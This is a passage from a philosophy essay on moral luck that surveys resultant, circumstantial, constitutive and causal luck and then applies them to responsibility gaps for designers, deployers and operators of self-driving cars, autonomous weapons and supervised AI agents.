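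Defenders of the control principle can answer that we can call a person vicious, or think less of him, without holding that he deserves blame. This answer works well for an envious man who never shows his envy. It is less convincing for ingratitude, because someone who made sacrifices for you seems to have a complaint against you in particular if you are ungrateful, and she could resent your attitude even if you always behaved politely. If her resentment is justified, at least some blame does not depend on control.

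### From the causes of a choice to free will

Luck affects choices as well as character, so a defender of the principle would not avoid it by judging only the choice itself. Nagel credits Joel Feinberg with observing that a coughing fit can interfere with a decision as easily as with the path of a bullet. More generally, if earlier circumstances beyond a person's control produce his acts of will, it is hard to see how he can be responsible even for those.

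Causal luck is the old problem of free will. Determinism is the thesis that past events and the laws of nature make every later event inevitable, including human choices. Compatibilists believe that people can be responsible for their choices even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists deny this. Nagel thinks responsibility is no safer if determinism is false, because a choice that nothing determined still looks like something that merely happened. Some incompatibilists reply that the person, and not any earlier event, causes the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why this would give a person control, when a billiard ball that caused things in the same way would have none.

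Determinism is also a problem for Swenson's equal prospects. If earlier events guarantee that someone will tell a lie worth 5 units of blame, that person's expected desert is −5. A compatibilist may answer that the person can have a real chance of acting rightly even in a deterministic world. Swenson responds that the person's situation would still seem unfair, since something beyond their control had already settled what they would do.

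Andrew Latus considers causal luck redundant because circumstantial and constitutive luck already cover it. This is plausible if the four kinds are a list of sources of luck. The past affects a choice by shaping the person who chooses and the situation they choose in, and it is hard to name a third way it could do so.

Hartman says that causal moral luck occurs when past states of affairs and laws of nature, all outside a person's control, causally determine what the person does and thereby affect how much praise or blame he deserves. A bad temper and a provocation may make a blow likely without making it inevitable. An incompatibilist can therefore accept that temper and provocation affect how much blame people deserve, while denying that anyone deserves blame for a blow that was inevitable. Latus may be right that causal luck has no separate source, but without it the list would omit a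 separate question, namely whether people can be responsible when the past leaves them only one possible choice. Kahn also doubts that the category is redundant, but gives no argument.

### The extensionless point

The argument as a whole removes one object of blame after another:

1. The control principle applies to praise and blame.
2. People do not control how their actions turn out, so we should judge only their intentions and choices.
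3. They do not control which situations they face, and different situations would have led to different intentions. We should therefore judge only what they would choose across many situations.
4. What they would choose depends on temperament and capacities that they did not give themselves. That leaves only the bare act of will.
5. Earlier circumstances beyond their control produce the act of will as well, so nothing remains to judge.

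Nagel writes that the area of genuine agency seems to shrink "to an extensionless point". The philosopher Galen Strawson accepts this result and concludes that nobody can be morally responsible for anything. Nagel regards the result as a paradox, because he cannot give up either the argument or the practice of judging people.

One could avoid the problem by rejecting the principle in the first step, but Nagel thinks people find that principle persuasive in each new case. He compares the problem with scepticism about knowledge. Ordinary standards for checking a belief seem reasonable, but anyone who applies them consistently finds that all beliefs ultimately depend on causes outside the believer's control, and begins to doubt that anyone knows anything.

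Nagel traces the problem to two ways of seeing a person. From the inside, people distinguish what they do from what happens to them, and they feel guilt and pride about what they do. When they blame others, they extend this view to them. From the outside, an action is one more event in a world the person did not make. The more causes of an action we discover, the more we see it from the outside, until there seems to be nobody to blame.

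A compatibilist can reply that people are responsible for what they actually do, whatever it depends on. A murderer might never have become cruel if his past had been different, but he did become cruel and commit the murder. Coercion and ignorance would still excuse people on this view. Nagel's only complaint is that the reply doesn't explain why doubts about responsibility arise, or what in the ordinary idea of an action makes people want to subtract whatever merely happened.

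Many compatibilists have since offered a partial explanation. They distinguish causes that prevent people from recognising and acting on good reasons from causes that leave this ability intact. An ordinary upbringing leaves it intact and a shove does not, although the person controls neither. If this is right, people who find Nagel's argument persuasive may be extending a sound rule about shoves to causes that are importantly different. That would be a reason to distrust their reaction, but it would not satisfy someone who still finds the argument persuasive after hearing the distinction.

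### Can one reject resultant luck alone?

Hartman says the most popular position in the debate is that luck in circumstances and character affects how much blame people deserve, while luck in results does not. He tests this position with five women. Four of them are compared here with the fifth, Merely Reckless, who drives home drunk, hits a kerb and hurts nobody.

| Character | What happens | Luck that separates her from Merely Reckless |
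|---|---|---|
| Killer | She drives in the same way and kills a pedestrian on the kerb | Resultant |
| No Start | She gets into her car drunk, but the engine fails | Usually circumstantial |
| Works Tonight | She would have driven drunk, but had to work and missed the party | Circumstantial |
| Scarred Childhood | She would have driven drunk if a drunk driver had not killed her father | Constitutive |

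On the popular position, Killer and Merely Reckless are equally blameworthy, and both are more blameworthy than the other three. Hartman argues that fairness cannot justify this. He suggests that it is fair to blame someone for an event only if the event depends at least partly on her free act or omission and she had a fair opportunity to avoid it. Merely Reckless meets both conditions for driving drunk, but Killer also meets them for the death, which was a foreseeable result of a drive she could have avoided. Anyone can avoid the risk of killing people in a drunk-driving crash by not driving drunk, but nobody can choose which circumstances will test her. If anything, then, resultant luck seems less unfair than the kinds that most philosophers accept.

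This is a good argument against anyone who rejects resultant luck because it is unfair, but others reject it for different reasons. Eduardo Rivera-López proposes that we accept moral luck only where the practice of holding people responsible needs it. People cannot make choices without circumstances, but we can judge their choices whatever the results. Kahn objects that results also create the possibilities within which people act for a purpose. This objection seems weak, because a gunman needs only to expect a result to have a purpose, and he has one even if he misses.

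Kahn offers another defence, in reply to an example from Hartman's book *In Defense of Moral Luck* (2017). Three assassins set out to kill. Sneezy has a sneezing fit and cannot fire, Off-Target fires but a bird stops the bullet, and Bullseye kills her victim. Hartman argues that if luck makes Off-Target more blameworthy than Sneezy, it can make Bullseye more blameworthy than Off-Target. Kahn replies that Off-Target controlled whether she fired, which is what we blame her for, while neither she nor Bullseye controlled whether the bullet arrived. In circumstantial luck, we judge what a person does in a situation that depends on luck, whereas in resultant luck, the outcome we judge is itself what depends on luck.

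Kahn's distinction makes the selective position consistent, but only for someone who follows Hanna in giving up the corollary, since Sneezy and Off-Target differ only because of a sneeze. It also separates the kinds differently from the popular position. Kahn classes constitutive luck with resultant luck, because an envious person's envy is both the thing that depends on luck and the thing we condemn. (Hanna himself suspects that all three kinds stand or fall together.)

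The most promising basis for the popular position is probably the view, which Talbert used against resultant luck, that blame is a response to disregard for others. An ungrateful person shows disregard whether or not he chose his attitude, and a collaborator shows it in what he does. Jenny has shown none, and a pedestrian's death adds none to the decision to drive drunk. However, this view does not separate results from circumstances as neatly as the popular position requires. No Start intended to drive drunk just as Merely Reckless did, and Sneezy was as determined to kill as Off-Target. If the intentions in each pair already showed the same disregard, the two people are equally blameworthy, even though most writers would call an engine failure or a sneeze luck in circumstances.

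## How the four kinds apply to designers, deployers and operators of automated systems

In the cases so far, one person acts and luck determines the result. Several people usually contribute to the harm an automated system causes, and often none of them chose what the system did. Designers build the system, deployers decide to put it into use, and operators use it or supervise it while it runs. For a self-driving taxi, these might be a software engineer, a taxi company and an employee who watches the road and can take the wheel. Someone who buys a self-driving car and rides in it is both deployer and operator.

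### Harm without a responsible person

A responsibility gap arises when an automated system causes harm and no human meets the usual conditions for moral responsibility. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze 2022) gives two main conditions besides having caused the harm. The person must have had some control over whether it happened, and must have known, or should have known, that it might. Goetze imagines armed drones that mistake a mountain village for an insurgent compound and kill a girl talking to a friend on a walkie-talkie. The programmers worked in large teams, long before the event, with machine-learning methods that make a system's behaviour hard to predict. The officers who activated the drones could not predict the drones' behaviour either, and would probably have noticed the mistake too late. Blaming the drones would be pointless, since they have no intentions and no grasp of moral reasons.

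People who see a responsibility gap conclude that nobody is responsible, because the people involved lacked control. Those who accept moral luck reject this inference, since they think people can deserve blame for things they did not control. Nagel's resultant luck cannot close the gap alone, because it only magnifies a fault that somebody has already committed. If the programmers and officers all took proper care, they are in the same position as the faultless truck driver, and the girl's death does not make them blameworthy.

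Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a gap more broadly, as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories allow and how much strong intuitions support. On this definition, resultant luck does affect the size of the gap. Suppose an engineer skips one minor test, and the error it would have caught kills twenty people. If outcomes never add to blame, the engineer is to blame only for a minor lapse, which is far less blame than most people would demand. If Nagel is right, the deaths greatly increase the engineer's blame, and the gap shrinks.

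*The Start Button Problem* (2025) tries to close the gap for deployers in another way. It argues that the control condition still holds because the commander chose to activate the autonomous weapon, so others can blame the commander if it kills the wrong person. By the same reasoning, the faultless truck driver would be to blame for the child's death because he chose to start his engine, but hardly anyone would blame him on that ground. The commander's choice shows only that we can assess the decision to activate the weapon. Nagel would say that the death makes the commander's blame worse if that decision was reckless, but a reasonable decision leaves no fault for the death to magnify.

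### The user whose car crashes

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, ask who should be responsible if self-driving cars are safer than human drivers but still sometimes crash. They consider users who have no duty to intervene and may be unable to. In Scenario A, users are responsible only for taking the risk of using a car. Because all users take much the same risk, they share the cost of every crash through a tax or compulsory insurance. In Scenario B, the user whose car crashes is blamed for the crash.

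Suppose 1,000 people use such cars, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of one serious crash in a year, independently of the others. The expected number of crashes is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. The probability of a year with none is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. If each crash costs $1 million, the scenarios compare as follows:

| Serious crashes in the year | Probability | Scenario A: cost per user | Scenario B: users to blame |
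|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | $0 | None |
| One | 37% | $1,000 | One |
| Two or more | 26% | $2,000 or more | Two or more |

In a year with one crash, Scenario B blames only one user, although all 1,000 did the same thing. This violates the corollary of the control principle. Scenario A treats all the users alike, and a fixed insurance premium of about $1,000 would also remove most of the variation between years. However, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think the users in Scenario A have done nothing blameworthy, so these users share a cost rather than the blame assigned in Scenario B.

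Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reject Scenario B and use it to argue against Nagel. He exempts from moral luck only drivers who are entirely without fault, and they argue that no driver ever is, since even careful driving puts other people at risk, often for no good reason. Luck would then affect how much blame every driver deserves, which they find absurd. They also object that, on Nagel's view, luck has no moral relevance for a faultless driver but suddenly matters a great deal once the driver is even slightly at fault.

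Nagel's rough formula of fault multiplied by seriousness has no such jump, because blame approaches zero as fault does. On the invented scale, a missed brake check is 1 unit of fault and a death is 10 units of seriousness. If merely using a safe self-driving car is 0.01 units of fault, a user whose car kills someone gets 0.01 × (1 + 10) = 0.11 units of blame, where the added 1 is the baseline for harmless faults. This is much less than the 1 unit for a missed brake check that harms nobody.

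The objection applies again if the disaster is large enough. If 50 deaths count as 500 units of seriousness, the same user gets 0.01 × 501 = 5.01 units, more than the 4 for a drunk driver who hurts nobody. Nagel could limit how much the seriousness of an outcome can add, or deny that using a safe car is a fault. If it is not a fault, he would reject Scenario B too, so the scenario's unfairness is not evidence against his view.

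The case is different for operators whose job is to watch the road. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept a duty to intervene if it reduces accidents and people can perform it, but they doubt that people can stay alert for long. Cars in Germany had about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009, so the user of a safer car might have to stay alert for some 2 million kilometres to prevent one crash. If people cannot do that, a state that blames them for inattention falsely accuses them, which Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin call a form of defamation.

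Operators who could have intervened but neglected to are a clearer case of moral luck. In *Driving with the Machine* (2022), an article for the Prindle Institute, the philosopher Daniel Story describes riding in a former student's Tesla. The student, Charlie, let the software drive but watched it closely and took over when it did something strange. Story argues that people who share a task can be to blame for what others contribute, and that Charlie is in a similar position with the software. If a driver's negligence leads to a crash that attention would have prevented, the driver is to blame for it, even if the designers are too. Story adds that designers are often better candidates for blame, because they have time to think.

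Two operators look at their phones for the same ten seconds, and the software misreads the road in only one of the cars. This is resultant luck. Story thinks the risk is special because it comes from an artificial agent. It is hard to see why this should affect the operator's blame, since the software's error plays the same part as the child who runs in front of the truck in Nagel's example.

### Answering for harm without being at fault

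Charlie told Story that he would probably feel mostly responsible for a crash even if he had been paying attention. Story, much like Williams, thinks such regret is appropriate in a blameless driver. Goetze bases a theory of designers' duties on a similar idea.

Goetze calls the relevant connection moral entanglement, which arises when the boundary between one's own agency and something else's behaviour is unclear. For example, if a child pours gravy over a cousin, the parents should apologise and help to clean up. Designers are entangled with their systems because they choose the training data, set the training goals and decide when training is finished. Officers and politicians who deploy an autonomous weapon are entangled with it too. If it kills an innocent child, they are not clearly to blame, but they should explain what happened, apologise and, where possible, compensate the family.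 The designers should also correct the system, or perhaps stop working on weapons.

Goetze relies on Williams's faultless driver rather than Nagel's kinds of luck. Goetze argues that bad luck gives people duties without making them blameworthy, so it does not conflict with the control principle. The explanation of these duties is less convincing. Goetze says the driver is entangled with his past self because he is unsure what he might have done differently. But even if he were certain he could have done nothing, he would surely still owe the family something. Goetze also holds that duties are stronger when the role matters more to a person's identity. An engineer who cares little about the profession would then owe victims less than a devoted colleague, which seems the wrong way round.

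Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, offers a simpler basis for such duties. He understands responsibility as answerability, which means that others can justifiably demand that a person explain and justify their conduct. He holds people answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, whether or not they were at fault. Every driver has an obligation to guard against hitting pedestrians, so the faultless truck driver must answer to the child's family, even if all he can say is that he did his best and failed.

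Kiener's argument starts from the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason you fail to act on persists as a reason to do the next best thing. If you cannot take your children to the beach today, you should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. The driver took precautions so that nobody would die, but someone did. The next best thing includes answering to the family, because dismissing the death as bad luck would disrespect them.

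He then imagines Carol, who designs the software of a self-driving car, and Dan, who owns or operates it. In one version, Carol's software speeds up the car when it misclassifies a gap in the fog as clear weather, and Dan has fitted tyres that grip badly on wet roads. Neither fault alone would have caused the crash, but both people are answerable for it. In another version, a glitch in Dan's settings makes the car accelerate. If it had not, a malfunction in Carol's backup system would have done the same. Only Dan is answerable here, because Carol's system did not cause anything.

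Carol therefore escapes answerability only because Dan's settings failed first, which she did not control. Kiener does not call this resultant luck, but it is luck in how her work turned out. It does not violate the control principle as long as that principle covers only praise and blame. But Kiener thinks others can blame someone who faultlessly causes harm and then refuses to answer for it. An unlucky engineer thus faces a moral test that an equally careful colleague never faces, which is circumstantial luck. If she fails the test, people blame her for refusing to answer, which she did control.

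On Kiener's view, a crash leaves too many responsible people, not too few. Engineers, testers, regulators, interface designers and users may all have contributed, and each is fully answerable. It is impractical to hold all of them to account and arbitrary to pick out a few. He suggests that someone could volunteer to answer, which would at least avoid the arbitrariness. Critics may object that people looking for someone responsible want somebody to blame. Kiener replies that these critics must explain why blame is still needed once a fair system of answerability exists. His reply is persuasive when everyone took proper care. When somebody did not, a demand for answers may reveal the fault.

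Others accept that gaps exist but deny that they matter. Cyr and Flummer discuss this view with the philosopher Huzeyfe Demirtas in *Responsibility for Consequences and the AI Responsibility Gap with Huzeyfe Demirtas*, an episode of their podcast *The Free Will Show*. Demirtas's papers include *AI Responsibility Gap: Not New, Inevitable, Unproblematic* and one on moral luck that calls for "a farewell to responsibility for consequences". The two positions fit together because, if nobody is ever responsible for consequences, even Zimmerman's successful gunman is not responsible for a death, and every harmful outcome leaves a gap, whether or not a machine was involved.

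Champagne replies in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* that a responsibility gap is undesirable by definition, as a calamity is, so nobody has to show that it is a problem. This definition settles how to use the word "gap", but it cannot show that anyone ought to have been responsible. If the intuition that somebody must be to blame is mistaken, we could give it up.

### Luck in the instructions

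A person who delegates work to an AI agent cannot check every step without losing the benefit of delegating. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing much of the supervision beforehand. The person in charge writes an agenda that sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh and the situations in which it must ask. Afterwards she inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. The paper's main example is the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages and meeting requests an hour. The agent might send an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, or decline so many meetings that a student loses contact with her supervisor.

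Baum and colleagues say that their proposal redistributes moral luck without abolishing it. The luck now lies in whether the agenda happened to anticipate the cases that arose, rather than in whether the agent happened to act well in a particular case. Suppose two heads of research groups write identical agendas that don't mention supervision. In one group the agent turns away a struggling student, while in the other no student asks for a meeting. This still looks like resultant luck, because writing an agenda is an act, and the two acts differ only in their results.

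Baum and colleagues acknowledge that people may turn bad luck into fault by calling an agenda inadequate just because it failed to cover a case. They reply that the head of the group is answerable for the harm whether or not she was at fault. She may then show that the agenda was adequate, or that she could not reasonably have known what it lacked. She is open to blame only if she has no such justification or excuse. If the agenda was sound but the system failed to follow it, the company that supplied the system must answer.

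This procedure is sensible, but it requires people to judge an agenda fairly after it has failed. Hindsight bias makes that difficult, as it did in the story of the two mothers. Inspectors who know that a student lost her supervisor may think that anyone would have foreseen the loss. Deployers could reduce this bias by asking some reviewers to assess the agenda without telling them what happened.

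Baum and colleagues add that accepting some "constitutive luck" is part of occupying a role. They cite the legal philosopher Tony Honoré for this, not Nagel, and seem to mean luck that comes with the role, whereas Nagel means luck in what a person is like. The head of the group may have the same character as someone who never had an agent to supervise, but with the role she accepts exposure to results and situations she cannot control. Nagel would call this resultant and circumstantial luck.

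### Circumstances, character and causes

Goetze briefly mentions a senior leader who insists on deploying an untested system despite warnings from technical staff. Goetze does not connect this example with circumstantial luck, but it can be extended to illustrate it. Engineers under such a leader must decide whether to go along, and some will. Engineers at a more careful company may never face that choice, though some of them would have gone along too. Nagel would call only the engineers who actually went along culpable, as with the German citizens under the Nazis.

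In automated systems, designers and deployers often decide the circumstances in which operators work. Kiener notes that interface designers affect how many alerts users get and how much attention they pay. A deployer can give an operator one screen to watch or twenty. An operator who misses a warning among hundreds of false alarms has had bad circumstantial luck, but somebody chose those circumstances and may be at fault for them.

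Constitutive luck also matters most for operators, because people differ in how long they can concentrate and how fast they react. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin say that drivers should not be held responsible for an accident if the average driver had no real chance of preventing it. This protects operators from impossible demands, but it does not excuse someone whose reactions are slower than average through no fault of his own if he misses an emergency that most people would have caught. A defender of the control principle could blame him for taking the job, but only if he knew, or should have known, that he was unsuited to it.

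On Adams's view of involuntary attitudes, an engineer who cares little about pedestrians may deserve blame for this indifference even if she never chose it. Goetze considers using this view to close the responsibility gap, but objects that it would leave unclear which of the many people behind a system is responsible for a particular harm. A system may also do what its developer abhors, and then the harm is no evidence of a bad attitude. A flaw in the system's own dispositions is a result of the developer's work, not a matter of her constitutive luck.

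If causal luck rules out responsibility for a choice because the choice has earlier causes beyond the person's control, it does so for the programmer and the truck driver alike. Someone who agrees with Galen Strawson that nobody is ever morally responsible must therefore deny that automation creates a new responsibility gap, since there was no responsibility to lose. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, similarly argue that the debate about gaps maps onto older debates about responsibility, particularly over the importance of reactive attitudes such as resentment. A sceptic who gives up resentment can still ask designers and deployers to explain a crash, compensate the victims and prevent the next one. This would preserve much of what Kiener wants from answerability, although a sceptic might regard it as a useful practice rather than a form of moral responsibility.
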